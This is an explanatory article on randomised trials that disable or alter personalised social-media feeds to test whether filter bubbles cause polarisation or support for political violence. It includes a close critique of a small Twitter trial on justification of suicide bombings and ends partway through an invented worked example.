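# Randomised experiments that switch off personalised feeds to test whether filter bubbles cause radicalisation

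## What is the claim that filter bubbles radicalise people?

Social media companies, search engines and video sites use software to personalise what each user sees, which means choosing or ordering material using predictions based on the user's data and past behaviour. A filter bubble is the narrowing of what a person sees that results from personalisation. Some researchers and policymakers suspect that filter bubbles push people towards political extremism, and a few of them to violence.

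To test the claim directly, researchers remove or weaken personalisation for a randomly chosen group of users, a treatment known as personalisation suppression, and later compare that group's attitudes with those of users whose feeds stayed as they were. Researchers have asked about political violence in few of these trials. In most, they have asked how people feel about their political opponents, which is a separate question.

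### The causal chain

The claim is really four claims in a row:

1. Software learns a person's preferences from clicks, likes, searches and the like.
2. The software selects material to fit those preferences, which narrows what the person sees.
3. Narrowed exposure hardens the person's attitudes.
4. Hardened attitudes turn into support for political violence, or into violence itself.

In *A Social Learning Theory Examination of the Complicity of Personalization Algorithms*, the criminologist Michael Wolfowicz used much the same argument to justify running a randomised trial. In his account, algorithms supply users with material and contacts that confirm their existing biases, and users end up among like-minded people who draw them towards more extreme positions.

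Any one of these links can fail even if the others hold. For example, the software may misjudge people. Eli Pariser, the activist who coined the term "filter bubble", complained in a 2011 interview in The Marginalian, *The Filter Bubble*, that what people "Like" is a poor proxy for what they would like to see.

Good predictions don't necessarily narrow what people see. The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, concluded that search engines and social media generally lead people to slightly more diverse news, the opposite of what Pariser feared. The review covers news use rather than everything in a feed, and it relies on studies of platforms as they were several years ago, so it weakens the second link but doesn't disprove it.

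A person can read one-sided material for years without their views hardening, and material from the other side can harden views too. Bail (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, reported a trial in which Twitter bots retweeted politicians and opinion leaders from the opposing camp for a month. The trial found that this exposure can increase polarisation. If that finding generalises, showing people opposing views to counter a filter bubble could backfire.

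The last link, from radical beliefs to violence, is the weakest numerically. Fewer than 1% of people who hold radical beliefs ever commit radical violence, according to *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021).

### Where the idea came from

People worried about the effects of like-minded company before they worried about feeds. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Republic.com* in 2001. According to a review by Dan Hunter, the book argued that perfect filtering of information would fracture public communication and lead to group polarisation, cascades of falsehood and more extremism.

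In *The Polarization of Extremes*, Sunstein (2007) supported the argument with an offline experiment. In Colorado in 2005, researchers put about 60 people into groups of five or six, with liberals from Boulder in some groups and conservatives from Colorado Springs in others. The groups discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and a climate treaty for 15 minutes. In almost every case, people's anonymous answers were more extreme after the discussion, and disagreement within each group shrank.

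Sunstein offered three explanations. People in such a group hear mostly arguments for one side. They also want the others to think well of them, so they shift towards the dominant view. And many are unsure at first, but become more confident, and therefore more extreme, when others agree with them. Each explanation could apply to a feed as well as a face-to-face group, although the second requires an audience whose opinion the person cares about, and someone who scrolls without posting may not have one. The Colorado result concerns opinions on policy and provides no evidence about violence.

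A decade later, in *A prison of our own design*, Sunstein (2017) named violent extremism as the most obvious reason to care about echo chambers, and also the narrowest. Most of the essay is about political deadlock and falsehoods.

In 2011, Pariser shifted attention from people's choices to the software. In his interview with The Marginalian, he described the filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters build for each user. In one of his examples, told in WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, two people searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One saw information about the spill and its environmental consequences, while the other saw stock tips, though two searches prove little. In the interview, Pariser stressed a milder harm than radicalisation. He worried that people would miss things they needed to know, such as news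 of the war in Afghanistan, because they seldom clicked on them.

Later critics added a concern about recommendation "rabbit holes", in which software leads a user step by step to more extreme material. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, mention this concern alongside the older one about sameness. Either problem can occur without the other, since a narrow feed could stay mild for years and a feed could drift towards extremes while showing quite varied material. Researchers have studied separately whether recommendations do lead people to extremist content.

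### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

An echo chamber is a social network in which people mostly meet others who agree with them. Wolfowicz, in *Bursting the Bubble on Echo Chambers of Radicalization*, distinguishes this type of network from the filter bubble, a process that affects it.

A hypothetical user called Tomasz is on the political right and follows 200 accounts. Half are like-minded sources (accounts whose leaning matches his own) and half are cross-cutting sources (accounts that lean the other way). He tends to click on the like-minded posts, so the software fills the top of his feed with them, and he rarely scrolls far enough to see the cross-cutting ones. This puts him in a filter bubble, but not in an echo chamber, because half the accounts he chose to follow lean the other way.

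Suppose instead that the platform shows Tomasz every post from the accounts he follows, newest first, with no prediction involved. Over the years, he has unfollowed everyone who annoyed him, and the 100 people he still follows all agree with him, so he is in an echo chamber without a filter bubble.

Switching personalisation off would transform a feed that an algorithm had made one-sided (a filter bubble), but not one that was one-sided because of whom the user chose to follow (an echo chamber). A trial that finds no effect may therefore have enrolled people who had already chosen one-sided surroundings. Filter bubbles and echo chambers can also reinforce each other. Platforms recommend accounts to follow as well as posts to read, so a filter bubble can help build an echo chamber.

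Researchers define echo chambers and filter bubbles differently. The Reuters Institute reviewers define an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that includes everything a person reads and watches, and a filter bubble as an echo chamber produced mainly by ranking algorithms. By that definition, studying one platform can't establish that someone is in an echo chamber, because a person with a lopsided Twitter feed may also watch the BBC. The reviewers cite British studies that estimate 6 to 8% of the public are in partisan online news echo chambers. Hartmann (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examined how differences in definition and measurement contribute to disagreement over whether echo chambers exist.

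### What "more extreme" can mean

Researchers in this field study four outcomes, and readers need to know which of them a trial measured to interpret its result. The questions below are examples.

| Outcome | Meaning | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive radicalisation | Coming to support or justify political violence, or to be willing to use it | "Is it justified to injure someone to advance a political goal you support?" |
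| Behavioural radicalisation | Taking part in political violence | "In the past year, have you attacked anyone for a political cause?" |
| Affective polarisation | The gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other | "From 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), how do you feel about supporters of each party?" |
| Ideological extremity | How far a person's political views lie from the middle | "Where do your views fall, from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative)?" |

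The score on the temperature question is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the opposing party. *Is political polarization dangerous*, a University of Bergen press release about an experiment in nine countries, gives the example of someone who rates their own party 90 and the opposing party 10, for a score of 80. On the seven-point scale, a 1 and a 7 are equally extreme.

Questions about violence are harder to write. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021), in *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*, criticised a widely used item that asks how far "violence" by one's own party is justified. Respondents must guess whether that means a shove or a murder. Four of the five possible answers also count as support, so a person who answers at random has an 80% chance of appearing to endorse violence. If 31% of a sample answered at random and nobody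 truly supported violence, the survey would still show 24.8% support. When Westwood and colleagues asked about specific acts and offered a neutral option, their median estimate was 2.4%, compared with 18.5% in earlier work. Some surveys do define the term. *Views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, for example, defined force or violence as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury.

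The outcomes can change independently. A pacifist may hold very radical economic views, and a person may despise the other party but still think anyone who attacks its members belongs in prison. An extreme position, measured as distance from the middle, can also be a good one. In a 2007 essay, Sunstein credits discussion among like-minded people with fuelling the antislavery and civil-rights movements.

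### The dispute over hostility and violence

Most feed trials measure affective polarisation, but scholars disagree about whether it is a valid proxy for support for violence.

In *Political Polarization and Political Violence*, Piazza (2023) argues that partisan hostility makes violence more acceptable and more common because it leads people to dehumanise opponents, turns politics into a moral struggle in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and makes groups easier to mobilise. Piazza tested the argument with a survey of 1,899 US residents and a comparison of countries over time. The country comparison is hard to interpret because a crisis can raise both hostility and violence without either causing the other.

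Experiments that lower hostility test Piazza's claim more directly, and their results mostly count against it. Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu tested 25 short interventions on 32,059 American partisans in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. Twenty-three reduced partisan animosity, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, but only five reduced support for partisan violence, by at most 2.8 points. Conservatism correlated positively with animosity and negatively with support for violence.

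In the nine-country experiment, asking people to list similarities between the two camps made them feel 3 to 10 points warmer towards opponents in the countries where it worked. According to the University of Bergen, people also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles. Support for aggression did not change.

These experiments have little room to detect a fall in support for violence because it starts so low (10.8 out of 100 in the comparison group of Voelkel and colleagues). They may also reveal little about hostility that builds over years, since participants read for only a few minutes, so Piazza could still be right about the long run. But if a trial shows that a calmer feed reduces hostility, it doesn't follow that the feed also reduces support for violence.

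### Why correlation cannot settle the matter

People with extreme views seek out extreme material, so a survey showing that people with radical opinions also see radical content does not establish which came first. A third factor, such as youth or poor self-control, may also cause both. The problem is worse with personalised feeds because they select content to match users' existing tastes, which by itself creates some correlation between what people believe and what they see.

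Most of the evidence is observational. In *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes*, Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022) found 49 observational studies and only four experiments. More recently, Opariuc-Dan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users once about their impressions of their own feeds, and they state that this design does not allow causal inference.

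Trends over time are also weak evidence that filter bubbles radicalise people. In 1960, about 5% of American Republicans said they would be displeased if their child married outside the party; by 2010, 49% did. Sunstein reports these figures but says it would be reckless to blame social media and the internet for the rise.

Random assignment deals with the problem by letting chance decide who gets which feed. One group might keep an algorithmic feed, in which software selects and orders posts, often including some from accounts the user does not follow. Another might get a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Researchers can also try re-ranking, which changes the order or selection of posts without removing the algorithm. Before the experiment, the groups will have roughly the same share of zealots, teenagers and people with poor self-control, and will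 also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure. If their attitudes differ afterwards, the feed is the likely cause, though the difference could also be due to chance.

### How to read the results

The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between people assigned to each condition, whether or not they stuck to it. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to a chronological feed and 300 of them switch back at once. If the change lowers hostility by 2 points among the other 700 and has no effect on the 300, the intention-to-treat effect is a fall of 1.4 points. Dropping the 300 would raise the estimate to 2 points, but they may be the most partisan participants, and without them the groups would no longer be comparable.

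Because attitude scales differ, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (s.d.), which measure the typical spread of answers. In Voelkel and colleagues' comparison group, animosity had an s.d. of 20.5 points, so the average reduction of 5 points they found is about a quarter of an s.d.

Measuring effects in standard deviations (s.d.) also shows how quickly they can shrink along the causal chain. Suppose suppression cuts like-minded exposure by 0.5 s.d., each s.d. of exposure moves hostility by 0.1 s.d., and each s.d. of hostility moves support for violence by 0.1 s.d. If suppression affects support for violence only through this chain, support changes by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 s.d., or about a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. These inputs are invented, but small effects at each step would produce a similarly small result.

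A 95% confidence interval is a range that accounts for chance, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. In the 2022 review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, the correlation between watching television and cognitive radicalisation was 0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.09. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no relationship, and they rule out a large one. The correlation for passive exposure to radical content online was 0.24, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.31. That interval excludes zero, but the correlation does not show whether the exposure or the radicalisation came first.

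An interaction effect is a treatment effect whose size or direction depends on another variable. If suppressing personalisation lowered support for violence by 4 points among people with politically mixed networks but had no effect among people in echo chambers, the average would hide that difference. *Examining the interactive effects of the filter bubble and the echo chamber*, by Wolfowicz, Weisburd and Hasisi, reported a trial measuring justification of suicide bombings in which the effect of suppression depended on the structure of a user's network.

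## How can an experiment switch personalisation off?

Researchers outside a social media company can't edit its software, so they either use the settings the company provides or alter the feed after it leaves the company's servers. Some instead work with the company or build the feed themselves. Every method still needs a way to decide which posts come first, so none removes selection altogether.

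### Starting with a new account

Participants open new accounts, which have no past clicks for the software to learn from. Those in the treatment group then disable the personalisation settings and decline the platform's recommendations. Wolfowicz, Weisburd and Hasisi used this method on Twitter in their trial on justification of suicide bombings.

Researchers can choose which participants change their settings, but some of the ranking may stay personalised because the platform controls what the settings do. Participants also still choose whom to follow. A screenshot of the settings page can confirm compliance only for the day a participant takes it, and people who change their own settings know that they have done so.

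Logging out does not necessarily switch personalisation off. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes how YouTube uses browser cookies to personalise recommendations for logged-out viewers.

Declining recommendations one by one works unevenly. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average, but had little effect on those that appear while a video is playing. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of negative feedback on TikTok wears off unless the user keeps giving it, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as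 much agency over their FYPs*.

### Paying people to stay on the chronological tab

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. The chronological feed removed X's ranking and any posts from accounts users didn't follow, but kept all posts from accounts they followed.

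Participants could switch back at any time, and the researchers relied mostly on self-reports to check whether they had. About 85% said they had used the assigned tab always or most of the time. Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded their setting, and 89% of them were on the assigned tab. This supports the self-reports, but these participants were volunteers, and the extension ran when they took the surveys rather than throughout the seven weeks.

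Non-compliance can dilute an effect more than it first appears to. If 15% of each group spent the whole period on the wrong tab, 85% of one group and 15% of the other would have the chronological feed. That gap of 70 percentage points would make the intention-to-treat effect 70% of the feed's effect. The problem seems to have been small in this trial, since Gauthier and colleagues got very similar estimates when they adjusted for self-reported compliance.

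The people most exposed to an algorithm may also be the most eager to return to it. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a US poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

Participants know which tab they are on. If they guess what the researchers hope to find, they may adjust their answers to fit, which is called a demand effect.

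### Having the platform assign the feed

A platform can change a participant's feed on its own servers, so the change applies to both the phone app and the website. Its records show what each person saw, so researchers don't have to rely on participants' memories or screenshots. The company doesn't have to tell participants which feed they have, although someone used to seeing close friends' posts first may well notice when posts appear in time order.

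Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that they detected no effect on polarisation.

The drawback is that researchers depend on the company, which decides whether a trial happens and can change the comparison group's feed during it. After the 2020 election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticises Guess and colleagues for not accounting for these changes. For part of their trial, the comparison group's algorithm may therefore have spread less misinformation than usual. X could also have changed its algorithm during the trial by Gauthier and colleagues without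 telling them.

### Intercepting the feed in the browser

A browser extension lets researchers alter a feed without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how to do it on X:

1. The participant opens X in a desktop browser, and X's server sends a batch of about 35 posts.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and sends it to the researchers' server.
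3. Software on that server, often a language model, scores the posts, for example by how hostile they are to the other party.
4. The server moves, removes or adds posts and returns the batch, which the browser displays as usual.

This is re-ranking, and it leaves much of the personalisation in place because X's algorithm has already chosen the 35 posts. Researchers can easily move a post down the feed, but they can't promote one that X never sent. When Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wanted to show some people more hostile political posts in their own trial, they had to borrow them from other participants' feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*).

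Extensions are good at keeping participants unaware of their condition. Scoring the posts delayed the first load by about three seconds, so the researchers imposed the same delay on the comparison groups. Only 24 of the 1,256 participants mentioned the delay afterwards, and 74% reported noticing no impact on their experience.

The extension also logs what people see, but only in that browser. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only on the web, and anyone who opened the phone app got the ordinary feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran an extension on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months. Both teams reported small reductions in hostility between parties, and Stray, Baker and colleagues expect the effects would have been larger if they could have reached mobile apps.

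Keeping people enrolled is difficult too. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension, and the analysis included the 9,386 who kept it for a week and completed at least one survey. The last survey received 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between conditions, so the losses needn't bias the comparison, but the people who stayed may be unusual.

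### Building the platform, or only the feed

Researchers who build an imitation platform control everything on it, so they can show every participant the same posts and vary only the order. This helps them detect small effects. Their server also records every click. Participants who see only one version have little to compare it with.

This control makes the experiment less realistic. The posts come from strangers, the site is unfamiliar, and people may behave differently because they know that researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). However, an imitation platform can switch personalisation off by showing posts in random order, which few people would tolerate for long on a real platform. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment that compared several rankings with both random order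 and engagement-based ranking, which favours posts likely to attract clicks and replies.

Bluesky, a social network resembling Twitter, offers a middle option because anyone can build a custom feed that users can choose to read in the ordinary app. *Paper Skygest* (2026), about a custom feed that recommends academic papers, explains that researchers can draw on every public Bluesky post, so they aren't limited, as the extension is, to what the platform sends.

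Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports a trial of this kind led by the psychologist William Brady. His team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky to use one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. The first was chronological, and the second imitated the engagement-based ranking of X and Meta. The third made very frequent posters and toxic posts less prominent, and favoured posts likely to start constructive conversations.

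Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. This is a measure of how hostile they thought other people were, not of their own affective polarisation or support for violence. The feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

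The researchers' server supplies a custom feed on Bluesky, so it can record when participants load that feed, but not how long they spend on Bluesky's other feeds. The feeds can look alike, so participants needn't know which algorithm they have, though time stamps may reveal a chronological one. Bluesky's users lean left and are used to choosing their own algorithms, so the results may not apply to Facebook.

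### Why "off" is not neutral

A chronological feed makes no predictions, but earlier predictions still affect it because users keep following accounts that the platform suggested. Suppose a platform originally suggested 60 of the 200 accounts that Tomasz, the hypothetical right-wing user, follows. When he moves to a chronological feed, the suggestions stop, but he still follows those 60 accounts. Newest-first order gives the most space to the accounts that post most. If each of the 60 posts ten times a day and each of the other 140 posts twice, the suggested accounts supply 600 of his 880 daily posts, or 68%.

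The trial by Gauthier and colleagues shows that an algorithm's influence can remain in a chronological feed. Participants who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one followed a larger number of conservative accounts by the end. In their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

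A chronological feed also changes several things at once. Guess and colleagues found that it substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. The amount of political and untrustworthy content they saw rose on both platforms, while uncivil content fell on Facebook. Some of these changes may push attitudes in opposite directions.

Even a single part of the change can be ambiguous. Someone who reads 200 posts a day on a personalised feed, 10% of them political, might read 150 on a chronological feed, 12% of them political. Politics would then take up a larger share of her feed, but she would see 18 political posts a day instead of 20.

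Switching to a chronological feed also changes different things on different platforms. The chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram contained more politics than the algorithmic ones. X's chronological feed contained slightly less (47% of posts against 50%), and Bluesky's contained less than its engagement-based feed. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in X's chronological feed and 11% in its algorithmic feed. Two trials of "the chronological feed" may therefore have tested rather different treatments.

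Switching off personalisation can change several things at once. A legislator who wants to know what would happen if a platform offered a chronological feed doesn't need to separate these changes, because users would get all of them. But to test whether filter bubbles radicalise people, researchers need to show that the treatment made exposure less narrow, and to separate the effect of that change from the effects of the others. For instance, they could add a group that loses an equal number of posts at random, or pay everyone to spend the same time on the platform.

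### Europe's legal off switch

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of their recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes this as roughly a version without personalisation. The law doesn't make it the default, so users have to select it.

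*Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) notes that the definition of profiling comes from Article 4 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The definition covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's preferences, interests or behaviour. While the Act was still a draft, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warned that a strict reading might exclude even Twitter's chronological timeline, because a user who follows an account is stating an interest.

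TikTok's main feed, the For You page, isn't built around the accounts a person follows, so TikTok had to fill the unpersonalised version with something else. When TikTok announced the option to switch off personalisation in Europe in August 2023, Tubefilter (2023) reported that the unpersonalised page would include popular videos. With personalisation off, the videos a person sees therefore depend partly on what other people like instead of on their own tastes.

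A platform's option to switch off personalisation may not change the feed much. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), Meta's auditors checked that users could find and change the recommender settings, but overlooked how users experience them. Researchers who rely on the option should therefore measure how much it changes the feed.

At least one team has run an experiment that turned personalisation off. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, report a two-week field experiment with 612 TikTok users in the EU. Turning personalisation off reduced problematic use of the app but had no measurable effect on affective polarisation. A conference abstract for what appears to be the same experiment, *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), describes a control group that used TikTok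 as normal. Neither summary mentions random assignment, so it may not be a randomised trial. If participants were randomised into two equal groups, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, but could easily have missed a much smaller one.

Another TikTok study, *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), had 88 people use their normal feed for one week and a less personalised feed the next. They used and enjoyed TikTok less in the second week. Everyone had the feeds in the same order, so the change could partly reflect the passing of time. The study reports no data on political attitudes.

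*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports that paying users of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, to deactivate personalisation for four weeks reduced their later use of the app but didn't change opinion polarisation. Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, planned a randomised trial for the winter of 2024–25 in which one group would log out and use Douyin as guests. A program would check eight times a day whether they had logged in, and participants would upload weekly screenshots of their screen time. These checks can detect logins, but they can't show whether the guest feed is still personalised.

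No outcome reported from TikTok or Douyin concerns political violence. There seems to be no published randomised trial that disables YouTube's recommendations and measures political attitudes. In *OtherTube* (2022), 41 people spent ten days using an extension that added strangers' recommendations without switching anything off.

### Comparing the methods

In the table, "control" means the researchers' control over what appears in the feed.

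| Method | Realism | Control | Independence from the platform | Mobile apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account, personalisation settings off | Medium: real platform, unfamiliar account | Low | High, while the settings exist | Yes |
| Payment to stay on the chronological tab | High | Low: the platform designs both feeds | High, while the tab exists | Yes, but compliance is hard to check |
| Assignment by the platform | High | High, if the company agrees | Low | Yes |
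| Browser extension | High on desktop | Medium: limited by the posts the platform sends | High | No |
| Imitation platform | Low | Very high | Complete | Only if researchers build an app |
| Custom feed on Bluesky | Medium: real use, unusual users | High | High, while the network stays open | Yes |

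## What did the trial that measured support for suicide bombing find?

Wolfowicz and colleagues randomly assigned new Twitter users to suppress personalisation or accept it, and three months later asked them whether suicide bombings are justified. Their answers measured cognitive radicalisation, not affective polarisation.

Suppressing personalisation had no detectable effect by itself, but it interacted with how far users' networks reached beyond their own group. Among users who suppressed personalisation, those with further-reaching networks were less likely to justify suicide bombings. The control group showed the opposite trend.

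Participants built these networks after the researchers had assigned them to a group, so randomisation doesn't make users with different networks comparable. The same pattern could appear even if Twitter changed nobody's mind.

### Who took part and what they did

The participants were 96 young men in East Jerusalem who didn't already use Twitter, according to a 2022 review of research on recommendation algorithms. Joe Whittaker of Swansea University wrote the review for GIFCT, a counter-terrorism forum that technology companies founded. The trial's data are from 2019, and Wolfowicz and colleagues published their paper online in August 2021.

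Men in the treatment group disabled personalisation, declined every recommendation and signed up with a new email address. Men in the control group used their existing email address and accepted the recommendations.

The control group accepted every suggestion, which is not quite how people ordinarily use Twitter, since most accept some suggestions and ignore others. Comparing this group with men who refused every suggestion should make an effect easier to detect, but it may also exaggerate what would happen if an ordinary user switched personalisation off.

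The email addresses could matter too. A platform can use an existing address to match a new account with people who already have its owner in their contacts. A man in the control group might soon have been following old schoolfriends, while a man with a new address had to look for people himself.

The researchers collected data on each man's network through Twitter's API, an interface that lets outside programs retrieve data. According to GIFCT, they didn't classify online content as extremist or not. It is therefore an assumption in this trial that suppression makes a feed less one-sided. If the treatment left the men's feeds largely unchanged, the absence of an average effect is weak evidence about filter bubbles.

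Neither the paper's abstract nor Wolfowicz's summary for the Hebrew University's cyber security centre gives the size of each group, how many men dropped out or how many followed their instructions. These figures could change the interpretation because the trial was so small. If each group had 48 men, each man who left or changed his answer would move his group's result by about two percentage points.

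Compliance would also have been hard to verify, because a list of the accounts a man follows doesn't show whether he found them himself or accepted a suggestion.

### Why the effect might depend on the network

The researchers expected an interaction because of social learning theory, which the criminologist Ronald Akers developed. It holds that people learn criminal behaviour in much the same way as they learn anything else. They adopt the views of friends and relatives about whether an act is acceptable, imitate people they admire, and tend to repeat whatever earns them approval. The people they see often and are close to influence them more.

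When planning the trial, Wolfowicz asked whether algorithms provide users with radicalising material and contacts in greater volume, frequency and intensity than they would otherwise encounter.

Akers later extended the theory to include a person's surroundings, creating social structure-social learning theory. In this version, a neighbourhood or social class affects crime mainly by influencing whom people learn from. Two boys with the same temperament may turn out differently because one lives on a street where the older boys steal cars.

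Wolfowicz applies this to Twitter by treating personalisation as part of a user's surroundings and the user's network as the place where learning happens. Wolfowicz also draws on a few criminologists who argue that the structure of a network may affect deviant beliefs more than who its members are.

Suppose a man follows 30 accounts from outside his own community. On a personalised feed, the software may place their posts so low that he never reaches them. With personalisation off, he sees more of their posts, so they have a better chance of influencing him. An outward-looking network should therefore make more difference when personalisation is off, which could appear in the results as an interaction.

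This argument would explain a weak relationship between networks and attitudes in the control group, but not the reversed one that Wolfowicz and colleagues report. One possible further explanation is that the algorithm selected the most infuriating posts by outsiders, which would fit Bail's finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. But Bail studied American partisans, and polarisation is a different outcome from support for suicide bombing.

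The theory also implies that people's surroundings change their networks. Wolfowicz likewise describes personalisation as a factor that shapes and determines network structures. If that is right, suppressing personalisation altered the networks that the researchers then used to divide up their participants.

### Measuring an echo chamber from its structure

To identify echo chambers, the trial relied on the structure of each man's ego-centric network, which consists of his contacts and the ties among them. Some researchers would instead call a network an echo chamber if 95% of the information in it on some topic is one-sided. Wolfowicz objects that there is nothing wrong with a network in which 95% of the information agrees that the world is round. Judging the slant of every post would also be subjective and hardly feasible.

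One of the measures was the E-I index, which compares external ties (those to people outside a group) with internal ties (those within it):

E-I index = (external ties − internal ties) / all ties

A man with 30 external and 70 internal ties scores (30 − 70) / 100 = −0.4. The index runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. A low score suggests an echo chamber.

The score depends on what counts as the group, which the abstract doesn't specify. If the group were a man's neighbourhood, a jihadist preacher abroad and a football club would both count as external ties, so an outward-looking network wouldn't necessarily be moderate. The preacher might count as internal if the group were people who share the man's politics.

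The abstract also names modularity, which measures how cleanly a network divides into clusters with many ties inside them and few between them. For a network with m ties, the formula is:

Q = the sum, over all clusters, of [w/m − (k/2m)²]

Here, w is the number of ties inside a cluster, and k is the sum of its members' tie counts. The term w/m is the share of all ties that fall inside the cluster. The squared term is the share expected there if each person kept the same number of ties but formed them at random.

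If a man's six contacts form two separate trios, and everyone in a trio knows the other two, there are six ties among them. Each trio has w = 3 and k = 6, so it contributes 3/6 − (6/12)² = 0.25, and modularity is 0.5. If the six contacts instead form a ring, in which each knows only the two people beside them, there are still six ties, but the best division into clusters gives a modularity of only 0.17.

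High modularity across a whole platform may be a sign of echo chambers, because users may have split into hostile camps. In one man's network, it could instead mean that his contacts come from several circles that have little to do with each other, such as his family, his workplace and a chess club. If all his contacts knew one another, his network would have a modularity of zero. This would explain why high modularity and a high E-I index were associated with the same result in the trial.

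In his own summary, though, Wolfowicz refers to density where the abstract refers to modularity. Density is the share of possible ties that exist. The two measures often move in opposite directions, since a network where everyone knows everyone has the maximum density and no modularity. But networks with the same density can differ in modularity. The two trios and the ring both have 6 of 15 possible ties, a density of 0.4, yet the trios' modularity is three times the ring's. The team may have tested both measures, or Wolfowicz may have used "density" loosely. He doesn't say whether denser networks went with more or less support for terrorism.

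### The interaction and the missing average effect

Wolfowicz and colleagues report that both the E-I index and modularity had a statistically significant interaction with the treatment. In the suppression group, men with higher scores were less likely to justify suicide bombings. In the abstract, the researchers describe "opposing trends" in the control group.

A significant interaction means that the two trends differ by more than chance would readily explain, but either trend alone may still be unreliable. For example, a steep fall in one group and a slight, uncertain rise in the other could produce a significant interaction. The abstract gives no coefficients or confidence intervals, so it doesn't show how steep either trend was.

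Suppressing personalisation did not directly affect radicalisation in any of the team's models, according to GIFCT. This result comes closest to answering the trial's original question, because Wolfowicz planned to compare the attitudes of the treatment and control groups. Random assignment fully protects a simple comparison of this kind against confounding.

"No direct effect" in a statistical model doesn't always mean "no average effect". When a model includes an interaction with the E-I index, the coefficient for suppression usually gives its effect on a man whose index is zero, meaning he has as many external ties as internal ones. The average effect across all participants could be different. The cleanest estimate of that average would be the difference between the two groups in the share of men who justified bombings, with no network measures involved.

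### How the pattern could appear without any effect

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 200 men join a trial, with 100 in each arm. In each arm, 50 men start with many online contacts, and 10% of them justify violence. The other 50 start with few, and 40% of them justify violence. Nobody's attitude changes during the trial.

The treatment changes the men's networks. In the control arm, Twitter suggests old friends to the well-connected men, who accept the suggestions and end up with inward networks. It has little information about the poorly connected men, so it suggests celebrities and news channels, and they end up with outward networks. In the treatment arm, where suggestions are suppressed, the well-connected men have to search for accounts and choose ones that interest them, which gives them outward networks. The poorly connected men look up only the few people they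 know, so their networks are inward.

| Starting position | Men in each arm | Share who justify violence | Network under suppression | Network in control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many online contacts | 50 | 10% | Outward | Inward |
| Few online contacts | 50 | 40% | Inward | Outward |

In both arms, 5 well-connected men and 20 poorly connected men justify violence, which is 25% of each arm. A researcher who compares the arms correctly finds no effect.

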